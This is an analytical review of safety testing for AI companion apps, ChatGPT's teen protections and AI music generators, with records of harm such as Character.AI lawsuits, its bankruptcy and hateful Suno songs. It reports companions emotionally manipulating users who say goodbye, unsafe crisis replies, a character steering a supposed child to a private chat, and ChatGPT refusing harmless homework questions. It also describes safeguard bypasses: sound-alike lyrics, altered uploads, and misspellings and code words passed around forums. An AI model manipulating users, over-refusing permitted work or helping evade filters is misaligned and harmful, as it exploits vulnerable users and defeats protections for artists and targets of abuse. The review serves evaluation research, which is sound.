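OpenAI says the alerts were missing because much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes several hours. In a statement to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the head of the testing team replied that several accounts had passed that point and still produced nothing. He didn't say how many, which matters. The accounts that did produce alerts had been linked for weeks and also had weeks of sensitive history, so either factor could explain the alerts. A fairer test would link all the accounts, wait a day, and then compare accounts with and without a sensitive history. For families, though, a delay of several hours is itself a gap in protection, and OpenAI added it to its help page only after reviewing the assessment.

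OpenAI says it can estimate from a person's behaviour whether an account belongs to a minor. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talked about middle school and puberty, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched to teen mode. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals, can take up to two weeks to decide, and applies weaker protections in the meantime. The test shows that a 13-year-old who enters a false birth date can go a week without the full teen protections, even after stating their real age, but it was too short to show that the system doesn't work.

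OpenAI also says its own, much larger data show an increase in the hotline resources displayed to users under 18. This could be true even if Common Sense Media's figures are right. If OpenAI is counting displays, the count would rise if more teenagers brought up a crisis, or if ChatGPT showed more hotlines to people who didn't need them. The rate of hotline displays per serious disclosure, along with an explanation of how OpenAI identified those disclosures, would settle the question.

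### What companions do when users say goodbye

Testers can use a few harmless messages to check whether a companion app pressures users to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. Heavy users are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to respond.

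The team then tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app that they expected to behave well. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a randomly chosen goodbye and saved the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two researchers sorted the replies by hand.

PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59% of the farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish never did. The average excluding Flourish is 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives this as the rate for all 1,200 farewells, but that total includes Flourish, which lowers the rate to about 31%. The abstract also describes the farewells as real, although a simulated user sent them to real apps.

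The manipulative replies used six tactics. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that the companion would be hurt if the user left. Others pressed the user for an answer, ignored the goodbye, or described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm.

To test whether these tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the study and then say goodbye. Each person received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and could then leave or keep chatting. In a later experiment, 1,137 other adults read one of these replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

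| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Hurt at being left | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Something to miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Goodbye ignored | 3% | not tested | not tested |

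(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.)

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. Hinting that they would miss something worked best, drawing about 16 times as many messages as the neutral farewell. The absolute effect was small, with 98 seconds of extra conversation compared with 16. People stayed out of curiosity or, with some of the other replies, because they were angry and wanted to object, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. In a third experiment, with 1,160 adults, the curiosity tactic worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen.

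The tactic that kept people longest did not measurably increase their intention to quit. A company that relied on complaints and cancellations to find manipulative replies would notice the ones that talked of restraint but probably miss the ones that hinted at something left unsaid.

The participants in these experiments were paid adults who had known the companion for 15 minutes, so the results don't show what happens to a lonely 14-year-old after six months. The test of the apps also doesn't show that the companies intended this behavior. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Users create many of the characters on such platforms, and some may have wanted a clingy one. A model trained on romantic fiction might also produce these lines without anyone asking for them. The effect on the user is the same, but a company might need to change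 its rules for characters in the first case and its training or system prompt in the second.

### Dedicated companions in a crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (October 2026) compared companion apps with general chatbots as simulated users moved from suicidal thoughts to planning. The users included a 13-year-old girl, men aged 19 and 42, and a 68-year-old widow. For each user and stage, the researchers held 40 conversations with companions and 40 with general chatbots (GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini and Grok), then counted the unsafe behaviours ("red flags") in each conversation.

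| Simulated user | Companions, thoughts | Companions, planning | General chatbots, thoughts | General chatbots, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widow, 68 | 11.2 | 29.2 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Man, 19 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Man, 42 | 9.5 | 17.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

The companions did worse at both stages, and the gap widened as the danger grew. With the widow, the companions' average rose by 18 red flags, while the general chatbots' average rose by about one.

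The "four companion apps" in this comparison are two apps: Replika, and Character.AI with three different characters, a therapist, a friend and a bully. Including the bully explains little of the result. It had the worst score with the widow at the planning stage, 33.4, but the other three average about 28. Replika's red flags, added up over nine kinds of behaviour, rose from about 6 per conversation to 18. Two apps provide little evidence for conclusions about a market with hundreds, and a count of red flags gives a clumsy phrase and a dangerous suggestion equal weight unless testers weight them by severity.

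Some of the pressure on users comes from parts of the app outside the conversation. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi by hand on factory-reset phones. One researcher per session followed a script: create an account and a character, explore the free features, then buy a subscription, use the paid features and cancel. The researchers also stayed away for 4 hours and for 25 hours, and recorded what notifications the app sent to bring them back. Two researchers then independently reviewed the recordings of each app's second and third sessions.

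All five apps had many dark patterns, meaning interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. The team counted 87 of one kind alone, those that involved misleading, hidden or delayed information. When a user closed a chat in HiWaifu, a pop-up suggested similar characters. In Linky, profiles that looked like real people sent unprompted messages. The researchers sent only a few messages to each character, so their study shows little about how these companions handle a crisis. But they would have found none of the pop-ups, notifications or payment screens if they had only sent text to a model and read the replies.

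### Meta's tests of its rivals

Meta's contractor Covalen secretly ran the largest known test with fake teenage accounts, a project called Cannes. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* describes the project, based on an investigation by WIRED. Hundreds of workers created accounts with birth dates that made the users under 18, sent prompts and images to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, and the project was still active in April 2026. WIRED saw a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, many of them written as if by a child in crisis. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds were about eating disorders, and at least 239 were about sex or romance.

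Meta called this responsible, industry-standard practice and said it does not train its models on what it learns from competitors' chatbots. None of the three rivals knew about the tests. Character.AI said the tests broke its terms of service, and OpenAI's terms forbid unsolicited safety testing. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said that a long project with accounts posing as children is not what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation. She also said that safety could become a cover for anticompetitive behaviour.

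The documents don't show what Meta did with the replies, as The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* points out. No failure rates are public either, so more than 45,000 prompts have added nothing to public knowledge about which chatbot is safest. Common Sense Media also invented ages and personas for its accounts. The important differences are that it published its method and results, and showed OpenAI a draft so that the company could correct errors. (Its testing institute is not free of industry ties: it takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates, as Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* discloses.)

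### Test accounts and scripted users

Test designers choose who plays the user and, separately, whether to send the messages to the finished product or to a model's API.

| Test | Who played the user | What it reached | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Staff, with prepared prompts and personas | ChatGPT accounts | Over 4,000 prompts in about ten weeks |
| De Freitas and colleagues | GPT-4o | Six companion apps | 1,200 farewells |
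| Mock and colleagues | An AI model with a defined profile | 18 chatbot APIs | 32,555 conversations |

Tests run by hand through user accounts come closest to what a teenager would use. Torney, who heads assessments at Common Sense Media's institute, writes in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that API tests often leave out features such as crisis features, age checks and parental controls. Testers could not have checked parental alerts over an API, or discovered that ChatGPT interrupted a simulated user's psychotic crisis to ask which of two replies she preferred.

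A full assessment can take weeks, according to Torney, and the company may have changed the product by the time the assessment is published. Companies also limit automated use of their apps, which is one reason so many researchers prefer the API. Mock and colleagues could not have run nearly as many conversations with human testers.

A fixed list of prompts is the easiest test to repeat, and Common Sense Media used one for its comparison before and after the launch. But a fixed list can't adapt to the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot asks whether the user is safe and the next prompt ignores the question, the conversation stops making sense. *SAFE-Teen* avoided this by having a model write each of the simulated teenager's messages based on the chatbot's last reply and the current point in a planned conversation of up to 20 exchanges. The teenager could push back against a safety limit only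 if the chatbot had set one. As a result, no two conversations were identical, so a tester needs many of them to get a meaningful average. In a live app, even identical prompts may reach a different model from one month to the next without the tester knowing.

Combining automated and manual testing keeps some of the advantages of each. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) used an API to develop prompts in seven areas, rewriting each up to 15 times. People then entered the prompts into a ChatGPT child account while the team watched the parent's inbox. Alerts arrived intermittently for physical harm, pornography and some health questions, and never for fraud, hate speech, malware or privacy violations. ChatGPT also refused some harmless homework questions, such as ones about anatomy, without alerting the parent. The automated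 stage saved work, but it selected prompts that had succeeded against the API, and the product's filters may have different weaknesses.

### Can anyone stand in for a teenager?

Researchers have done little to measure how adult testers and language models posing as 13-year-olds differ from real ones. Ersoz and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write their starting prompts and did not check them against real children's messages or with specialists in child development. They warn that children may misspell words, switch languages, repeat themselves or wander off the subject in ways that a model doesn't imitate. Mock and colleagues had clinicians judge whether their simulated teenagers sounded realistic, without telling them which of several candidate models had written the messages. This is a useful check on tone, but it can't show that a real teenager would have sent the same message at that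 point or kept talking at all.

Whether an adult or a teenager types the messages hardly matters when testing parental alerts. If a clear statement of suicidal intent produces no alert when an adult types it, there is little reason to expect one when a teenager does, provided that the account is set up properly. The tester's age matters a great deal when testing age estimation, because OpenAI's system looks at the age of the account, the times of day it is active and how the person uses it. An adult who sends hundreds of prompts in a week at work may not look like a schoolchild, whatever the messages contain.

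Indirect signs of distress fall in between. Testers who write a persona know what is wrong with the character, and may make the hints clearer than a frightened teenager would. If so, chatbots would miss a larger share of real crises than of simulated ones. Common Sense Media uses examples of real conversations between children when it plans its tests, which should help, although children may write differently to a chatbot than to each other. Testers could check this directly by comparing how often a chatbot fails on simulated conversations and on real ones that teenagers and their parents had agreed to share.

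Emotional dependence is the hardest risk to test with simulated users because they can't become attached to anyone. Testers can count how often a companion claims to have feelings or objects to a goodbye, but they need studies of real people to measure the effect. De Freitas and colleagues used a simulated user to find the tactics and measured the response in real adults.

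## Tests of music generators

Testers of music generators need simulated users less than testers of companion apps do, because most failures appear in the finished song. Unlike with companion apps, the people harmed are usually songwriters, singers or the targets of abusive lyrics, and the user who asked for the song may be delighted with it. A company that relies on user complaints will therefore hear about few of these failures.

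### Four risks and the ways in

A generated song can copy an existing song, imitate a singer without their consent, or deceive listeners into thinking it is a real artist's leaked track. Its lyrics can be hateful or harass a specific person, such as a classmate. One song can have several of these problems at once.

Kirschner's (2025) conference talk on red-teaming music generators, *Please (Don't) Stop the Music*, concentrated on hateful and harassing content. He lists propaganda, recruitment, income for extremist groups, music meant to shock or disorient, and targeted harassment. He tested the two main providers, got past their safety filters and designed a classifier to stop harmful songs more reliably. The abstract gives no failure rates, so it is more useful as a list of harms than as evidence of how often filters fail.

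Music generators mainly take lyrics, a description of the style, and uploaded audio as input. More than 100 million people have used one such generator, Suno. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), its v6 models also take images and video, and users can change a single lyric or chorus by asking in plain language. Testers of v6 should therefore try escalating their requests in small steps, as they would with a chatbot.

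Some generators turn a vague request, such as one for calm study music, into a fuller description by looking up detailed captions in a database. The user never sees these captions. *Mental Damage* (2026) examines what happens when an attacker plants captions in the database, an attack similar to indirect prompt injection.

### Why a lyric filter misses a tune

A lyric filter compares the submitted words with known lyrics, and may also look for slurs or artists' names. It can't check the melody, because the model creates it after the words pass the filter. If the model has memorised a song, lyrics close to the original may be enough to make it reproduce the tune.

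Two researchers showed Complete Music Update, a music industry news site, evidence that Suno had also produced the lyrics of well-known songs, including "American Pie", often in full and over music that didn't resemble the original. A filter on the user's input would miss this too, because Suno's own lyric-writing model supplied the words.

*AUTEUR* (2026), which red-teams sound generators in general, similarly argues that a text filter's approval of a description doesn't establish that the resulting sound is safe. The model also may not produce something harmful even when the prompt describes it, so a tester who reads only the prompts can miss harmful outputs or flag harmless ones.

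### Lyrics that sound like the original

Roh and colleagues tested this weakness in *Bob's Confetti* (2025, since revised). They took songs from American and Korean charts and had a language model rewrite the lyrics to sound like the originals but mean something else. In Eminem's "Lose Yourself", "mom's spaghetti" became "Bob's confetti". They scored each rewrite from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the original's speech sounds, rhymes, syllable counts and stresses, and kept those scoring at least 0.65. They gave these rewrites to Suno, which blocked the original English lyrics, and selected about 30 outputs for the final analysis.

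A judge model based on GPT-4o compared each output with the original recording and scored their similarity in melody, rhythm, harmony, the singer's identity and style. The paper's headline figures average the first three scores.

| Lyrics given to Suno | Melody | Rhythm | Harmony | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 13.7% |
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 42.2% |
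| Sound-alike rewrite | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 91% |

The 91% is the judge's impression of overall closeness, so it doesn't mean that 91% of the notes match.

Roh and colleagues propose that the models memorize songs partly as sound patterns. The training data pairs particular syllables, rhymes and stresses with a tune, so other words with the same pattern can later retrieve that tune, whatever they mean. The researchers' evidence comes from YuE, an open model. Its internal representations of the original and rewritten lyrics had an average similarity of 0.90, where 1 is the maximum, while a separate model that compares meanings scored the lyrics' similarity at 0.71.

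These two numbers are on different scales, and interpreting the first requires knowing how YuE scores unrelated lyrics. If those score 0.85, a score of 0.90 means little. The rewrites also kept many of the original's small words, such as "his" and "the", which could raise the score regardless of sound.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that lyrics matter. The researchers gave YuE the exact lyrics of one Mandarin ballad, first with no style description and then with three different ones. The melody score stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. For this song at least, a filter on the style description would have done almost nothing.

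### How much of the 91% holds up

The same paper lists results for 11 songs, with three outputs planned for each, and these average only 0.76 over melody, rhythm and harmony. The revised version contains both this average and the 91%. The 91% comes from the comparison with paraphrases and random words. For that comparison, the paper gives the number of outputs for each control but not the number of sound-alike outputs. The 0.76 is the better summary, although results differ widely between songs.

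| Songs | Average similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Four K-pop songs | 0.90 | 0.84–0.95 |
| Three rap songs | 0.80 | 0.63–0.90 |
| Four English-language pop songs | 0.58 | 0.45–0.87 |

The K-pop scores may be high partly because the lyrics changed so little. One rewrite of "Gangnam Style" scored 0.998 on the model that compares meanings, though that model was built mainly for English. The printed rewrite of "APT." leaves whole lines intact. If Suno accepts lyrics nearly identical to the original, that is a simpler failure than the one the paper describes, and a better text filter might fix it.

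The control groups are small. Random words produced six outputs, four for "Lose Yourself" and two for "DNA". In the 11-song table, sound-alike lyrics for those two songs average 0.71 when weighted the same way. That is about five times the score for random words, so the effect is probably real.

The results for the eight paraphrases cast doubt on the claim that only the sound of the lyrics matters, not their meaning. The paraphrases scored 0.60 on melody, not far below the 0.74 average for sound-alike lyrics across the 11 songs. They did badly mainly on rhythm, where they scored lower than random words. But the researchers had deliberately given them different syllable counts from the original lyrics, which makes the original rhythm hard to keep whether or not the model remembers the song.

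Sound-alike lyrics may also have raised the judge's scores. The audio it scored included the singing, and it wasn't instructed to ignore the words. Two songs with nearly the same syllables will sound somewhat alike even if their tunes differ. Roh and colleagues checked that the judge gave low scores to unrelated pairs of songs (12 to 30 out of 100), but those pairs had unrelated lyrics too. A better check would set the sound-alike lyrics to a deliberately different tune and see whether the score falls.

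In a separate test, fifteen listeners who were told to ignore the words rated songs by YuE. They heard more similarity when YuE had been given the exact lyrics than when given variations or paraphrases. They didn't rate Suno's sound-alike songs. An automatic cover-song detector did, but it gave "HUMBLE." and "Espresso" the same score, while the judge rated their melodies at 0.90 and 0.43.

The researchers selected rewrites that sounded close to the originals and set no threshold for a successful copy, so none of these figures is an attack success rate. The study gives good reason to think altered lyrics could lead Suno to produce music close to several famous songs, but a company can't use it to estimate how often this would happen.

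### A larger test with original lyrics

Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Encoder*, tested far more songs on a different model, the open ACE-Step 1.5. They gave it the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs by 100 artists, changing the lyrics only where an artist's own name appeared. A cover-song matcher then compared each output with all 2,000 original recordings.

When ACE-Step also wrote its own style description from the lyrics, the correct original was among the ten closest matches for 5.5% of the songs, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. Without that description, the figure was 2.2%. Both rates are well above chance, so ACE-Step seems to copy some songs, but only a minority, even when the lyrics are almost unaltered. Its developers haven't documented its training data, so some of the 2,000 songs may never have been in it, and the model couldn't have copied those.

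The researchers also tested whether ACE-Step could identify a song's artist from the lyrics alone. A simple classifier using the model's internal states picked the right artist out of 100 in 34.4% of cases, compared with 8.5% for a classifier using word frequencies. A similar classifier was right 10.9% of the time on the generated audio and 44.9% of the time on the original recordings.

Removing an artist's name from a prompt can therefore leave other clues to the artist. But "artist" here refers only to the label on the lyrics. The result doesn't show that the generated voice resembles the singer's, and the classifier may be responding to tempo or instruments.

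### Uploaded recordings

In April 2026, Terrence O'Brien tested Suno's copyright checks for The Verge, using songs such as Beyoncé's "Freedom" and Black Sabbath's "Paranoid", according to We Rave You's *Journalist exposes how easy it is to bypass Suno’s copyright safeguards* (2026). The German technology site heise reports in *Suno* that simple changes made with free software often got a well-known recording past the upload check, and that Suno's paid editing tool could then produce instrumental versions confusingly similar to the original. Newer models changed more of the music but kept recognisable structures. The lyric check blocked exact copies but often missed slightly altered ones.

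The most important finding for setting priorities is that some lesser-known songs passed without any changes. This failure can happen without an attacker, because a user may upload such a song without realising the problem. It also affects independent musicians, who are less able than a large record company to watch for copies.

Audible Magic, which checks uploads to Suno, says its technology blocks copyrighted recordings, but a matching service can only block recordings it recognises. Suno could measure how often the service misses copyrighted songs by uploading unaltered ones of varying popularity, with the owners' permission, and reporting the share blocked at each level of popularity. Heise's report on The Verge's test can't supply this figure because it gives no success rates, and it mentions no reply from Suno.

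### Imitated voices and hateful lyrics

Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), writes in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that the company has never allowed prompts for specific artists. When a prompt names an artist, Suno replaces the name with a description of musical characteristics. It also left artists' names out of its training metadata. This deals with the most direct request, but the description might itself lead to an imitation. Vohra and colleagues cite two studies in which descriptions alone led generators to imitate artists, though the evidence in one is anecdotal and the other covers only two artists.

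Testers need to judge the singing as well as the prompt. They could play generated songs to people who know the artist, mixed with songs by human singers in a similar style. If listeners name the artist as often for the human singers' songs as for the generated ones, the generator has probably reproduced a style rather than a particular voice.

Suno's rules forbid using someone's voice without permission and presenting deceptive audio as authentic. Wieduwilt (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI music, reports that the company was also developing an impersonation detector in June 2026. A detector can't determine whether a song is deceptive, because that depends on what the user does with it. For example, an imitation played as a joke at a party may become fraud if someone posts it as a leaked single.

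The closest measurements for hateful lyrics come from tests of speech generators. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) found that conventional text-to-speech models had no safety mechanism and turned harmful text into audio. Models built on language models often refused, and GPT-4o-mini-audio rejected over 80% of the harmful text in one dataset. A music generator that sings whatever lyrics it receives would, like the conventional models, depend entirely on filters to block hateful ones.

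A fixed list of banned words makes a poor filter for songs, because acceptable language varies with genre. *Music Arena* (2025), a platform for comparing music generators, has a language model reject profanity that would be unusual for the style, so swearing can pass in heavy metal but not in a nursery rhyme. The rule is sensible, but testers should check whether the filter also allows abuse of a real person in harsher genres. They should also try lyrics that humiliate a named person without offensive words, since neither a word list nor a rule about profanity would catch them.

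### Measuring memorisation

A developer can look for memorisation by searching the training data for the closest match to each output. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), which concerns a model that writes notes instead of audio, compares each new melody with every melody in the training set. Let d₁ be its distance from the closest one and d₂ its distance from the second closest. If d₁ is very small and d₂ is much larger, the model has probably reproduced one particular song. If the two are similar, the melody may simply be typical of its genre. The memorisation ratio is then

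songs classified as memorised / all generated songs

This rule can fail when the training data contain several versions of a song, such as a studio recording and a cover. Both distances would then be small, and a copy would look like a common type of melody. In image generators, duplicates in the training data make copying more likely. If the same is true of music, the rule will tend to miss the songs that a model is most likely to copy.

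*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) adds human listeners. The researchers searched the training set for matches to each generated stem (a single instrument or voice part) and had people judge the closest ones. They distinguished copied recordings, which match in both composition and timbre (the character of the sound), from copied compositions. Their system records the rights holders whose music went into each output, and the audit looked for copies of music whose rights holders were missing from that record. The researchers reused exact inputs from training to make copying as likely as possible, and found only one such copy. That is encouraging, but the count excludes copies whose rights holders were on the record, so it doesn't measure total memorisation.

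Outsiders can't run such a search on a commercial generator without its training data. They can compare outputs with songs they already know, which may reveal copying but can't rule it out. Songs released after the model's training ended would be a useful control. The model can't have memorised them, so their scores would show how much similarity comes from the lyrics, the genre and chance.

Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) note in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* that no standard protocol has emerged for evaluating music generators, particularly those that produce full songs with lyrics. Two developers who both report low memorisation may therefore have measured different things.

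### What a check on the output could catch

Roh and colleagues first considered a better lyric filter. They expected sound-alike lyrics to stand out by matching a known song closely in sound but not in meaning. But in a test with only three samples of each kind, the attacks scored 0.84 for similarity of meaning, slightly higher than legitimate lyrics on related themes (0.80). The filter would also block many parodies, because people often write them to sound like a known song but mean something different.

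Checking the finished song avoids guessing what the model will do with the words. Different failures need different checks:

| Failure | Possible check on the finished song |
|---|---|
| Copied recording | Audio fingerprint |
| Copied tune in a new performance | Melody or cover-song matching |
| Copied words over new music | Transcription, then lyric matching |
| Imitated singer | Voice comparison |
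| Hateful or harassing lyrics | Transcription, then review by a judge model or a person |

Roh and colleagues suggest fingerprinting like that used by Shazam to identify songs. This works best on a particular recording and could easily miss a new performance of the same tune, which their sound-alike lyrics seem to have produced. Melody matching would catch new performances better but raise more false alarms, since many songs share chords and short phrases. If copies are rare, most of the songs it flags could be false alarms, as with judge models.

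A correct match isn't always a violation. Roh and colleagues included "Jingle Bells", which is long out of copyright. A songwriter may also upload her own released single, and the fingerprint alone doesn't show whether the uploader has the rights to it. Testers should include such cases to measure how often the checks block legitimate use.

Suno apparently checked content at upload but not at export when heise described The Verge's test. In August, Shulman announced watermarks, fingerprints and limits on downloads. *AI Music Startup Suno Is Adding a Watermark to Songs* (Gil, 2026) concludes that the changes seem aimed mainly at people who mass-produce songs and collect royalties with fake streams. A watermark can help a streaming service identify a song as Suno's, but it doesn't show whether the song copies somebody else's. Shulman describes screening uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorised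 use of artists' work.

The Verge and Roh et al. tested models that Suno is now replacing. Axios reports that Suno built the new model, v6, from the ground up and trained it on licensed Warner music and data from its users. Sony and Universal dispute in court that the training was free of unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Licensing doesn't prevent memorisation, since a model can reproduce a licensed song as easily as any other. If the user data include near-copies that people made with earlier models, v6 could also have learned songs from those.

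Testers would need to repeat the lyric and upload tests separately on v6 and on v6-mini, the version that free users get. The results wouldn't apply to Udio or Google's Lyria, where testers would first have to find out which inputs and outputs each company checks.

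## Records of harm and misuse from released products

Testers can show that an app can fail, but not that the failure hurt anyone. Evidence of harm comes from lawsuits, bankruptcy papers, official complaints and searches of public forums, and its reliability varies a lot. A lawsuit contains one side's allegations. A settlement ends the case without deciding who was right. A finding requires a court or regulator to weigh evidence from both sides. The best-known case about a companion app ended without a finding.

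### A death and sexual conversations with minors

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes a mental breakdown closely tied to his sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI character. His mother sued. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, but at that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle her lawsuit and several others that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. No court decided whether the chats caused his death.

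The evidence on sexual conversations with minors consists mostly of allegations by state officials. In November 2026, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia described chats in which characters "drew children and adults into explicit sexual conversations". They also described minors confiding in characters that posed as therapists and physicians. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) notes that these are the officials' characterisations, not a court's findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a complaint by Kentucky cites company records showing more than 21.6 million US accounts, but this figure doesn't show how many accounts contain sexual conversations with a child.

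Court papers can contain tests as well as real cases. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a sexual exchange between a Character.AI character who gave his age as 21 and a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. The exchange is now in a public bankruptcy filing. The app filtered one of the messages, and the character then tried to move the supposed child to a private chat. This is good evidence that blocking a single message didn't stop the conversation, but it doesn't show how often real children have such conversations. Anyone compiling incidents from court filings could easily mistake it for a real child's case.

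Most of these events happened before Character.AI changed its app. In 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in 2026 it announced further safety measures, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The older cases are therefore a poor guide to what a 14-year-old would encounter on the app today, unless the child gets past the age check. Despite the settlements, the company still faced private lawsuits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators in December 2026, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

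### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating while it deals with its debts and sells assets under court supervision. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the chief executive as attributing the filing to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first, then potential liabilities from litigation. By the company's account, the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy but were not the only cause.

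The first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million in cash. It had been formed one day before Character.AI chose it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required the company to name it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

On 2 December, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a higher bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The buyer would get the brand, the apps, the AI models and users' chat histories, and would keep the service running. Disney would separately pay $20 million for certain assets, including a non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property. As of 5 December, both deals still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

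Reports of Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale of chat histories are correct. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) described a package covering more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. The package also contained IP addresses and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude at least the children's conversations. Character.AI now says the buyer will not receive any accounts of under-18 users or associated data.

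That may not cover everything children wrote. Someone who was 16 in early 2024 is now an adult with an adult account, and a 13-year-old who entered a false birth date is also recorded as an adult. The states had objected to the sale of any chats that users created while they were minors, which is a wider category than the accounts of people who are under 18 now. The company's announcement doesn't make clear whether these older chats are covered.

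The attorneys general cite a privacy policy that told users Character.AI does not sell personal information, but the company argues that the same policy permits a transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy official, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider appointing one but didn't require it.

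Sending prompts to a chatbot won't reveal the risk that its company fails and sells users' chats, because that can happen even if the chatbot behaves perfectly. Testers could check how long the app keeps conversations, since a company that deletes old chats would have much less to sell. They could also check whether deleting a conversation removes it from storage and what the terms allow if the company fails.

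### Hateful songs in circulation

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, found songs made with the music generator Suno on the forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms and on the messaging service Telegram. ADL's *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate* describes songs that mocked victims of the Holocaust, used racial slurs and praised the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. One was a love song that alluded to burning down a federal building.

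Suno refused openly violent or hateful prompts. People got around this with deliberate misspellings, code words and descriptions that gave a racist slogan an innocent meaning. They then posted the methods that worked to a forum. Users who learn from the forum start with a tested attack, so a company can't assume that a workaround will stay rare just because it took a long time to find.

The ADL writes of a "vast library" of such songs but describes only about a dozen. It doesn't explain how it searched for songs or chose its examples. Suno limited prompts to 200 characters at the time, so the examples come from a much older version of the product.

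In *Melodies of Malice*, Lopes (2024) looked more closely at one forum, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He collected and analysed the exchanges in which people made and shared these songs, as he explains in a shorter article, *Understanding How AI Fuels the Creation and Spread of Extremist Music*. He found thousands of posts since late 2023, and songs in English, German, Portuguese, Arabic and Dutch. He doesn't say how many songs he analysed or how he decided which exchanges were relevant.

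Lopes also describes how the users work. Few write their own lyrics. They get the words from a chatbot, paste them into a music generator, post the song and ask for criticism. A beginner who complained about his melody got advice on labelling the verses and choosing instruments. Users often release the same lyrics in several genres to reach different listeners. If one generator refuses, they may try another. A company that tests only its own generator will miss how easily a user can bring in lyrics from elsewhere. It may also count a refusal as a success even if the user then turns to a competitor.

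The most useful detail for testers is that users submitted harmless-looking words that sound like slurs when sung. Roh and colleagues exploited the same gap between spelling and sound when they used sound-alike lyrics to reproduce famous tunes. Lopes recommends that companies set up red teams to look for these phonetic workarounds. Transcribing the finished song might catch some of them, but a transcription system could also produce the harmless spelling, so testers would need to check it on sung slurs. Transcription wouldn't help with code words, which are dangerous because of what they mean to a particular audience.

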